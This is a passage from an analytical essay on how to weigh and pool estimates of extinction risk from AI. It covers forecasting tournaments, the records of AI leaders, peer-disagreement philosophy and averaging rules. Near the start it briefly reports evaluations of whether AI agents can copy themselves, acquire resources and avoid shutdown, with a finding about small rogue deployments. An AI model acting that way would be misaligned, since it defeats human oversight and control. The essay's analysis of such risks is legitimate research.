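A sceptic in the same example starts at 1 percent and would move to 3.37 or 0.41 percent, depending on how the crux resolves. At least half of each group had a crux that was roughly as informative as this or more so.

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more if the answer was yes, and concerned participants would worry less if it was no. But the researchers expected the answer to shrink the typical gap between the two groups only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. In early 2026, METR found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them hard to remove, which partly supports a yes. New forecasts from the same 22 people would show whether the sceptics respond to such evidence.

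On other questions, the concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or from an AI caught seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group would learn much about extinction from AI's much-debated effects on the economy in the next few years. Both would learn a lot from hearing that their own peers had changed their minds, which could be a sensible way to find out about new evidence or could be conformity.

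The groups largely agreed about how capable AI will become. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates were fairly close for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, with the concerned group at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30. Sceptics expected slower change, doubted that AI systems would often develop dangerous goals, thought it would remain hard to kill everyone, and had more faith in society's response. Even so, many of them found their own estimates worrying, and one wrote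 that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

These differences reflected two ways of thinking about an unprecedented event. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust arguments with several steps. One commenter on the summary thought they had no choice, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, while the other side can just point to the past. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but said that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, and that the concerned participants' arguments had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records.

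The reply is fair, since a good reason for needing a long argument doesn't make the argument more reliable. But the sceptics' expectation of slow change can be tested against questions that have already been settled.

### How the settled questions turned out

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these outcomes with the forecasts. Four of the 38 questions were about tests of AI ability. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

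| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were clearly further off. A likelihood ratio roughly measures how much this should count. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the result favours the experts' view of AI progress by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1, which would be strong evidence if the outcomes were independent. They weren't, because the same general improvement in language models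 was behind all of them. If the four amount to one surprise, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only two to four.

The experts did not have this advantage on other subjects. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In each case the experts expected more of the new technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

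Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the typical participant did not beat either of two rules that need no knowledge of the subject, which were to assume that nothing changes or to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but this median still did not beat the trend rule.

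Participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their opinions about long-term risk, which is the most important result for weighing extinction estimates. The most accurate quarter was not consistently more or less worried than the rest. With 169 participants, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation stronger than about 0.15 in either direction, so a close link between accuracy and worry should have been visible.

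A weaker link could have gone undetected, because the accuracy score combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Someone who understood AI very well but knew nothing about carbon capture might have finished in the middle of the ranking. A correlation based only on the AI questions would be a better test, but it would rest on four results driven by the same trend, which isn't enough to separate skill from luck very well.

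### Faster than almost anyone expected

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts of AI progress since the tournament and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd calculates that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

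Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has a stake in this conclusion because he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. But he also reports forecasts he got wrong. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September. He gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by the end of 2027. By his account, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026.

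Almost everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed that December, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. As late as the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at only 5 percent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

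Other reviews are more favorable to the forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that one survey's median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, close to the actual 40.7. The same survey's forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the predictions that 352 AI researchers made in 2016 about 32 milestones with what had happened by early 2023, and finds them "just right" overall. AI researchers have therefore not always been too cautious, since they predicted well over a period of about six years before doing badly over the next few.

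Test scores may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal figures to argue that the length of real tasks AI can complete there grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. He criticizes *AI 2027*, among other forecasts. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and it describes a scenario of very rapid progress. Todd estimates that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in that scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. Both may be right, since the scenario did well on revenue and test scores, while Naam measures the length of real tasks. If the danger comes from AI doing long, messy projects without supervision, Naam's measure is more relevant, although it covers only a few months.

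Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations for why good forecasters keep making the same mistake about AI. One is that they were unlucky once: all AI abilities improve together, so dozens of wrong forecasts may amount to a single error, and the next few years may go the other way. The other is that their method doesn't suit AI. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust a little for present circumstances. People who started from a theory, such as the claim that more computing power reliably produces more capable models, have done better on AI so far, although forecasting from theory does worse in most fields. If the method is at fault, the error could extend to forecasts of extinction, which has no past frequency to start from.

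### Dated forecasts by Amodei, Huang and LeCun

Company leaders may have done well as a group even if some of them did badly, so their individual records need checking too. Anyone checking them has to decide in advance which forecasts to count, because almost everyone has been right about something. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who advertised his successes heavily although his methods were not very good.

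A public forecast about AI counts here if its deadline passed before December 2026 and a stranger could check the outcome. One researcher quoted in *2025 in AI predictions* guessed that by December 2026 "the RSI loop on algorithms will probably be closed". That guess has a date, but a stranger couldn't check it because there is no agreed test for when the loop of recursive self-improvement (RSI) has closed.

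| Speaker | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | March 2025: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | September 2025 | Counts: missed |
| Amodei | August 2023: in two or three years, an hour's conversation with a model could be like talking to a well-educated person | August 2026 | Looks right, but "could" leaves nothing to check |
| Amodei's company | March 2025: AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
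| Huang | March 2024: AI will pass any human test within five years | March 2029 | Not yet due |
| Huang | September 2026: the world will not end in 2030 | End of 2030 | Not yet due |
| LeCun | January 2025: within about five years, hardly anyone will use large language models as the core of an AI system | January 2030 | Not yet due |

Of these six, only Amodei's forecast about code counts, and it was wrong. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger also grades it as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). He was mostly wrong about the timing, at least for his own company, where Claude was writing over 80 percent of the merged code by June 2026. The delay was roughly what Todd recommends allowing for.

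Anthropic's prediction for early 2027 will be a much harder test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes the prediction specific enough to check and gives reasons to doubt it. AI's results in mathematics have since made it look less far-fetched, but it covers most disciplines, including biology and engineering.

Counting only forecasts with deadlines is a little generous to LeCun. In January 2022 he said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. His claim had no deadline, so it doesn't count, but its quick failure is a mark against his judgement of language models.

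The same website lists failed predictions by three other people in this debate, all of whom expected AI to advance faster than it did. Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. But the site covers the most publicized predictions, which tend to be the boldest, and only five had been resolved by September 2026, so its success rate of one in five doesn't show how well AI leaders forecast in general.

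Amodei has one settled forecast and Huang and LeCun have none, so their records can't show which of the three is the best forecaster. A reader who trusts one of them for having been right about AI is probably thinking of a broader judgement, such as Amodei's early belief in language models or Huang's early bet on AI chips. Those judgements were good, but neither man attached a probability that anyone could score.

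### From "right about capabilities" to "right about extinction"

Some people argue that builders foresaw AI's rapid progress when others didn't, so others should now believe them about the danger. This argument holds only if builders did predict progress better, if they did so because they understand AI, and if the same understanding makes them good judges of extinction risk.

Todd's review and the tournament both support the claim that people close to AI have predicted its progress better than superforecasters have, though neither examined the safety researchers who give most of the high extinction estimates.

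It is less clear that better understanding was the reason. Someone who always expects rapid progress will seem insightful whenever progress is rapid. To distinguish that habit from insight, a reader would need to know how accurate the person's forecasts were when progress was slow, or whether they predicted which abilities would come late. Hinton's prediction about radiologists suggests that even a brilliant researcher can habitually expect too much too soon, and the tournament's experts showed a similar tendency in their forecasts about hydrogen and carbon capture.

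The argument is weakest where it moves from these predictions to extinction. Benchmark scores and dates bear on the first of Carlsmith's six steps, whether very capable systems become possible, and revenue bears on the second, whether people have strong incentives to build them. Someone could predict all of these perfectly and know nothing about the other four steps, which concern alignment, control and the consequences of failure.

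Agreement about AI capabilities would do little to resolve the disagreement about risk in the adversarial collaboration. Suppose everyone learned for certain that AI will outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, and that no catastrophe is possible without such AI. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.12 percent to 0.12 / 0.90, or 0.13 percent, and the median concerned participant's from 20 percent to 20 / 0.88, or 23 percent. The two estimates would still differ by a factor of about 170.

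This calculation leaves out a weakness in the sceptics' position. Their belief that the world changes slowly supports both their low estimate of extinction and their late date for AI taking over from humans. Superforecasters who relied on similar reasoning underestimated AI progress year after year. If AI keeps improving faster than the sceptics expect, governments and companies will have less time to notice and fix problems, so forecasters' records on the speed of progress are also some evidence about the chances of keeping AI under control.

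The 2022 tournament shows roughly how much this would change superforecasters' estimates. In a follow-up question, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2 percent to 1 percent when they assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. It might rise further if they assumed arrival in the 2020s. But 1 percent is still far below Hubinger's estimate, so being wrong about the speed of AI accounts for only part of their disagreement with him.

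Amodei and Huang both expected AI to improve quickly, and both have been broadly right, so we can't use their records on capabilities to choose between them either. They disagree about whether people can keep very capable systems under control, and benchmark scores haven't settled that question.

Waiting a few years will not tell us much about who is right. If Hubinger's estimate is a 10 percent risk over ten years, spread evenly, it implies a 95.6 percent chance that humanity survives to the end of 2030, while Huang's implies 100 percent. If humanity does survive, a reader who thought the two equally likely to be right should raise the chance that Huang was right from 50 to 51 percent. The change would be even smaller if Hubinger thinks most of the risk comes later.

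Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on such forecasts is slow and that good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Superforecasters have proven their skill only over periods much shorter than the more than 70 years left until 2100. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which they predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted those 60 days away.

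The best available stand-ins for extinction are disasters too small to end humanity. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses within a few years. If one group keeps predicting correctly how often AI systems escape control, how much harm they do and how quickly people stop them, it will have a record on the later steps Carlsmith describes that benchmark scores can't provide.

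The project's AI forecasters have so far put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. AI systems now match superforecasters on ordinary questions, but like the superforecasters they have underestimated AI progress, so their figures may also be too low.

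## Combining estimates that are not independent

If forecasting records don't show whom to believe, a reader might average everyone's estimates instead. Averaging helps when people's errors are independent, because guesses that are too high partly cancel guesses that are too low. It helps much less when people have borrowed from one another, and people who estimate AI risk have been comparing numbers for years.

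### Hinton's two numbers

In a question-and-answer session that METR published in June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton explained how he adjusts his own estimate for other people's opinions. He put the existential risk at more than 50 percent, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He said a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" was 10 to 20 percent.

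Hinton's higher number, 50 percent, is his independent impression, based on his own reasons alone. His lower one, 10 to 20 percent, also allows for colleagues who disagree. He gives both sincerely, but people usually repeat only one. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes the higher number, and Scribner's article quotes the lower. Hinton gave both in 2024, so his repeating the lower one after the incidents of summer 2026 doesn't show that he had become less worried. Readers who see the two quotations separately could mistake them for a change of mind between 2024 and August 2026.

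Averaging Hinton's lower number with his colleagues' estimates would count the colleagues twice. Take four invented researchers whose independent impressions are 50, 5, 5 and 5 percent, an average of 16.25 percent. The first one listens to the other three and, like Hinton, reports an adjusted figure of 16.25, while they go on reporting 5. The average of the four reports is

(16.25 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 7.8 percent,

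which is less than half the average of their impressions. The first researcher's own reasons now determine only a quarter of a quarter, or one-sixteenth, of the result, and each colleague's determine five-sixteenths. By being modest, the first researcher has lost most of their influence.

If all four adjust in this way, the average is right but the agreement is misleading. Each reports 16.25 percent, so an outsider sees four experts with the same opinion, even though their own reasons would lead them to estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

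The remedy is to ask people for both their independent impression and their estimate after adjusting for what others think. AI researchers in the 2023 survey were asked what probability they "put on" extinction or disempowerment, and they could reasonably have answered with either. Independent impressions are the ones to average. A reader who wants to rely on Hinton alone should use his adjusted figure, because it already allows for what his colleagues think.

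### Whether to move towards the other side

Hinton moved a long way towards people who disagreed with him, and philosophers dispute whether people should do this. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, points out that everyone has limited evidence and sometimes misjudges it. When two equally competent people look at roughly the same evidence and reach different answers, at least one has made a mistake, and it could be either. Christensen concludes that people should often become much less confident when they face such disagreement.

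Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a stricter rule, the equal weight view. He defines a peer as someone you consider just as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagree. In his example, two friends watch a horse race and become equally sure that different horses won. If one friend could reasonably be 70 percent confident that he was right, he would have gained some evidence that he was the better judge. After a hundred such disagreements, he could be almost certain of it without ever seeing an official result. Elga finds this absurd, so he thinks each friend should give the other's opinion the same weight as his own.

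Thomas Kelly (2006) argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that someone who has weighed the evidence correctly may keep their opinion even if an equally able person disagrees. One of two equally good judges can do better on a particular occasion, just as two equally good chess players don't always draw. The number of people on each side may also be an accident. Kelly imagines a tyrant who kills everyone on one side of a philosophical dispute. The survivors all agree, but their arguments are no better than before. Laboratories also change the balance of opinion, though less drastically, when they attract or lose people who are worried about AI.

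Kelly makes his own argument about double counting, that a person who has fully taken in a colleague's evidence may have no further reason to count the colleague's belief. Similarly, an insurer considers a driver's age because teenagers are more reckless on average. If it knew exactly how one teenager drove, it should ignore her age, which was only a stand-in for her driving. Kelly doesn't think this argument is decisive, but it is a reason for some caution. A reader who has worked through Carlsmith's six steps should not raise their estimate merely because other people found the same steps convincing.

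Kelly's advice is hard to follow, because someone who has misjudged the evidence will usually feel sure of having judged it well. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that under Elga's advice, two people who have both reasoned badly could make their beliefs reasonable just by splitting the difference. Kelly later came to think that the original evidence and the opinions of one's peers both count. Elga has qualified his position too, because someone who always moves towards the views of able critics would have to move away from that policy when able critics, such as Kelly, reject it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, therefore recommends moving towards critics' views on many subjects but not on disagreement itself.

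### People who don't accept each other as equals

Hubinger and Huang are not peers in Kelly's sense, because they haven't seen the same evidence. Kelly thinks we should give considerable weight to the opinion of someone who has all our evidence and more, or who is less biased than we are. This gives Huang a reason to defer to Hubinger about how unreleased models behave, but not about whether governments could contain those models.

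Elga's rule also covers unequal advisers. Before thinking about the disputed question, you estimate how likely the other person is to be right if you disagree, and you weight their opinion accordingly. That estimate depends partly on the circumstances of the disagreement. In an example Elga borrows from Christensen, two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The first can reasonably trust his own answer, because $280 seems insane. But if the second friend finds $28 just as ridiculous, and they have been wrong equally often in such disputes, the first loses that advantage. Huang calls the extinction warnings nonsense, and Hubinger presumably thinks little of a 0 percent estimate, so their low opinions of each other's answers are poor evidence for either answer.

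In Elga's harder case, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls, how much rights matter, and when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants. Because Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, she doesn't expect her to be right about abortion, and Elga's rule doesn't require her to move toward Beth's view. If Ann set aside abortion and all the related questions, she would have no clear opinion of how good a judge Beth is, so the rule would give no answer.

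The sceptics and concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration were in much the same position, since they also disagreed about many of the questions behind their estimates. Under Elga's rule, each group could reasonably finish the debate with an estimate close to its original one. Elga accepts that in practice people will defer most to those who already agree with them on related questions, but says they should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind. That may be reasonable for each person, but it gives two opposed camps no way to settle their dispute.

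Most readers are not committed to either camp. Kelly allows that when someone can't examine the evidence, another person's belief can stand in for it. He and Elga would therefore give similar advice to a reader who can't check the technical arguments, which is to weigh each side by how likely its members are to have judged well. They differ more over what to do when a reader can assess the arguments. Neither says exactly how to combine 10 percent and 1 percent into one number, and Elga warns that his view does not in general mean simply averaging probabilities.

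### Shared arguments, workplaces and anchors

Elga accepts that if 99 people you regard as equals have independently assessed a question, their opinions should swamp yours. The reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If five people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and decide separately, the majority will be right about 68 percent of the time. With 99 people, it will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if 98 of them copy the remaining person, the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time, the same as one person alone.

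A group can do worse than its members would alone if, for instance, they all follow a confident colleague who is right only 55 percent of the time. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* uses theorems like Condorcet's to estimate how much damage such dependence does. *Belief dependence* (2019) proposes asking whether someone should have expected the agreement. If a reader could have been certain beforehand that twenty people would agree, their shared opinion is worth only as much as one person's.

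For numerical estimates, the usual measure of dependence is the correlation between people's errors, written ρ. If n people are equally reliable and every pair of errors has the same correlation, their average is as good as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With no correlation, five people count as five. If ρ is 0.5, they count as 1.7, and even a thousand people count as slightly less than two. This also limits what a survey of laboratory staff could achieve. With 385 answers, researchers would know fairly precisely what the staff think. But if the staff's errors had a correlation of 0.5, those answers would be no better a guide to the risk itself than two independent opinions.

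Nobody can measure this correlation for extinction estimates without knowing the right answer, but there are good reasons to think it is high. Many worried researchers rely on the argument that power is useful for almost any aim, and if that argument is wrong, their estimates are all too high. Hubinger and Christiano both commented on a draft of Carlsmith's report, so their opinions and his are not independent. Sceptics also share assumptions, such as that the world will keep changing slowly.

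People who work together also talk to each other and see much of the same evidence. Axios reported that Coxon's warning became much more explosive when Hubinger publicly backed it. But because the two had worked at the same company, Hubinger's support was weaker evidence than support from an equally well-informed stranger would have been. Axios also noted that influential figures such as Hinton had taken a similar position for years. That makes Hubinger's opinion look less eccentric but also less independent, since he almost certainly knew their views.

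Some estimates may have started from someone else's number. Psychologists call such a number an anchor, because people who hear one before answering tend to stay close to it. Leike's range of 10 to 90 percent is a likely example. His interviewer had just given the same range in the exchange that *If Anyone Builds It* reproduces. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, had already used the same range in 2022 for a related question about AI takeover.

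Hinton's adjusted range has a similar problem. TechSpot quotes him as saying he was in the "unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" on a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI taking over. The two estimates count as separate opinions only if neither man moved towards the other's, and Hinton has said that he adjusts his for what other people think.

Anchors don't always produce agreement. The organisers of the 2022 tournament showed participants earlier expert estimates where these existed, and the superforecasters' answers still varied enormously. Matching numbers are also more convincing when people explain how they reached them. Bengio said in 2023 that his 20 percent drew partly on a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity. A reader can compare those steps with Carlsmith's and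 see which assumptions the two estimates share.

### The answers of 241 language models

Language models' estimates are an extreme case of opinions with a common source. In November 2026 Kauk put the main extinction question from the 2023 survey to 241 models from 33 developers, five times at every reasoning setting and without web access. The median estimate was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models were between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the AI researchers who answered the same question. Loss of control was the most likely cause in 88 percent of the models' answers.

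Kauk doesn't think the models reached their 241 answers independently. They learned from much of the same text, which may well have included the survey and its results, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Giving them more time to reason barely changed their estimates, which is consistent with repeating a familiar number. Kauk explains the answers as a rough average of what people have written, shaped further by alignment training. Anyone who knew how developers train models could have predicted much of the agreement, so the 241 answers probably provide little more evidence than one answer would.

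The effect of price is harder to explain as an echo. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical answer rose from 7.0 percent for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) to 13.2 percent for those at $16. More capable models may understand the danger better, or they may remember more of what worried people have written. If greater capability raised the estimate, newer models should give higher answers than older ones at the same price. Kauk found no clear sign of that, though his data can't rule out a modest increase. Newer models did agree with each other more closely.

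The models can't all have picked up their 10 percent from Hubinger, because about half of them came out before 5 March 2026, six months before his post. But similar figures had circulated for years, so the models could have picked it up elsewhere. A better test, which Kauk suggests, would be to withhold published estimates from a model's training data and see whether it still gave a similar answer.

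Until someone runs that test, a reader who has already counted the human estimates shouldn't add the models' estimates as well. That would repeat the mistake of averaging Hinton's adjusted figure with the opinions he had adjusted for. The models' estimates could also influence human ones. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans, and someone who asks a chatbot about the risk and then answers a survey might give its 10 percent as their own opinion.

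### Rules for combining probabilities

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule. The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean, which adds the probabilities and divides by the number of people:

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

A common alternative is the geometric mean of odds. Each probability p becomes odds of o = p / (1 − p). The next step is to multiply the odds together, take the nth root and turn the result back into a probability:

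O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and P = O / (1 + O).

*Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who asks two experts how likely an event is, hears 10 percent from one and 1 percent from the other, and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5 percent, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2 percent. If one of the experts must be right, and each is equally likely to be, the correct probability is 5.5 percent, which is half of 10 plus half of 1.

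Critics of the geometric mean also use a more extreme example, in which two surveyors inspect a holiday flat. One puts the chance that it collapses tonight at 50 percent, and the other at 0.00000000001 percent. The geometric mean of odds gives about one in three million, which sounds safe, but a sensible guest would not stay there. The arithmetic mean gives 25 percent.

The geometric mean of the odds has a different advantage, which is that the group responds to evidence as a single rational person would. If new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by ten, it also multiplies the pooled odds by ten. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities doesn't have this property. After such evidence, the experts at 10 and 1 percent would move to 52.6 and 9.2 percent, which average 30.9 percent, but applying the same evidence directly to their earlier mean of 5.5 percent would give 36.8 percent.

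On ordinary questions, the geometric mean has also done slightly better. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues compared the rules on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. In a later test on 847 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean had a Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better) of 0.130, and the arithmetic mean 0.138. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the arithmetic mean's score to 0.122, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of mean.

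Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis at Delft in the Netherlands, developed a way to weight experts by performance. They first answer "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't, giving a range for each quantity. The analyst scores their calibration, C, which measures whether the true values fall inside and outside those ranges as often as they should, and their informativeness, I, which is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is w = C × I, or zero if their calibration is too poor, and the pooled probability is

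P = (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

Weighting experts by their accuracy on seed questions rewards demonstrated skill instead of fame or confidence, but the seed questions need to resemble the real one. Nobody has settled questions about human extinction to use, so the analyst would have to choose substitutes, and that choice could decide the result. In the 2022 tournament, for example, questions about AI would have favoured the AI experts, while questions about hydrogen prices would have favoured the superforecasters.

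### A worked example

In this example, four people estimate the chance of the same event at 25, 10, 3 and 0.4 percent. These numbers resemble Amodei's estimate, the low end of Hubinger's, and the AI experts' and superforecasters' medians for 2100 from the 2022 tournament. The real estimates cover different events and dates, so the result illustrates the rules but is not an estimate of extinction risk.

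The arithmetic mean is 38.4 / 4, or 9.6 percent. For the geometric mean, the odds are 0.333, 0.111, 0.0309 and 0.00402. Their product is about 0.0000046, and its fourth root, 0.0463, is the geometric mean of the odds. Converted back to a probability, that is 0.0463 / 1.0463, or 4.4 percent. The two means differ by more than a factor of two, even though none of the four answers is extreme. The table shows the effect of adding a fifth person.

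| Fifth person's estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fifth person | 9.6% | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Exactly zero | 7.7% | 0% | 3% |
| 0.01%, or one in 10,000 | 7.7% | 1.3% | 3% |
| One in a million | 7.7% | 0.5% | 3% |
| One in a billion | 7.7% | 0.14% | 3% |
| 99.99% | 27.7% | 35.1% | 10% |

If the fifth person says "zero", as Huang did, the arithmetic mean falls by about two percentage points however a reader interprets the word. The geometric mean depends almost entirely on that interpretation. If the zero is taken literally, the geometric mean is also zero, whatever the other four people said. Reading it as one in 10,000 instead of one in a billion makes the pooled estimate nearly ten times as high. A fifth person as certain of doom as Yampolskiy has a similar effect in the other direction.

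The median is less sensitive to extreme answers, since it doesn't matter how far below 3 percent the fifth person's estimate is. But with so few people, adding one can move the median from 6.5 percent to 3 or 10.

Some forecasters "extremise" the pooled estimate by raising its odds to a power greater than one, to correct for people who stay too close to 50 percent. A power of 2.5 would shrink the four people's 4.4 percent to about 0.05 percent. Extremising at that strength made the logarithmic score worse in the Metaculus test, and nobody knows whether people who estimate extinction risk stay too close to 50 percent or move too far from it.

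### Five colleagues or one

Using the formulas also requires deciding who counts as a separate person. In the next table, four colleagues join one of the original four people and give the same answer as that person, so five people say 25 percent or five say 0.4 percent, depending on which person they join. The reader can count their answers as five independent estimates, as one, or as 1.7, the number implied by a correlation of 0.5.

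| How the five colleagues count | All say 25%: arithmetic | All say 25%: geometric | All say 0.4%: arithmetic | All say 0.4%: geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As one voice | 9.6% | 4.4% | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| As 1.7 voices | 11.8% | 5.8% | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| As five voices | 17.3% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 1.3% |

Under the geometric rule, the pooled estimate ranges from 1.3 to 11.1 percent, even though nobody has offered a new argument. An outspoken laboratory could raise the average just by having more of its staff post their numbers, and a team of like-minded forecasters could lower it the same way. Before counting such people separately, a reader should ask whether they made their estimates before discussing them and whether they relied on different evidence.

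Pooling within each camp first makes the result less sensitive to how many people each camp contains. The geometric mean suits estimates from people who weigh similar considerations a little differently, while the arithmetic mean suits estimates based on rival pictures of the world, only one of which can be right. In this example, the worried camp, with estimates of 25 and 10 percent, has a geometric mean of 16.1 percent, and the sceptical camp, with estimates of 3 and 0.4 percent, has one of 1.1 percent. The arithmetic mean of the two camps is 8.6 percent. Counting the four extra colleagues in full changes it only to 11.4 percent if they all estimate 25 percent, or 8.4 percent if they all estimate 0.4 percent.

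A plain average of the camps assumes that each is equally likely to be right. A reader who gave the sceptical camp an 80 percent chance of being right would get 0.2 × 16.1 + 0.8 × 1.1, or 4.1 percent, but no pooling formula can determine what chance to give each camp.

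## Whether numbers without a tested method should guide policy

A reader who pools estimates by camp still has to judge how likely each camp is to be right. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on numbers that rest on such judgements. They reissued the essay more than two years later because they thought talk of p(doom) was influencing public debate and policy more than ever. They wrote that the new estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024.

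### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can defend a probability in three ways. She can point to similar past cases, as an insurer does when it prices a driver's risk of an accident. She can also derive the number from a theory that other people accept, or ask people to trust her judgement. They argue that extinction by AI has no suitable past cases and no adequate theory, and that nobody can check anyone's judgement about it. If so, the percentage expresses only how worried the forecaster feels, even though it looks like a measurement.

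One argument against using these numbers to guide policy starts from the political premise that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that bans the release of open models owes an explanation to the people and companies that would have used them. A researcher's estimate of a 10 percent risk is not enough unless the researcher can explain how they reached it.

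Narayanan and Kapoor object to using extinction probabilities in public policy, not to forecasting in general. They largely agree that people can sensibly give probabilities to unique events, and they support forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores and effects on jobs. Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. They call their objection empirical, so better evidence could in principle answer it.

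### Past cases and theory

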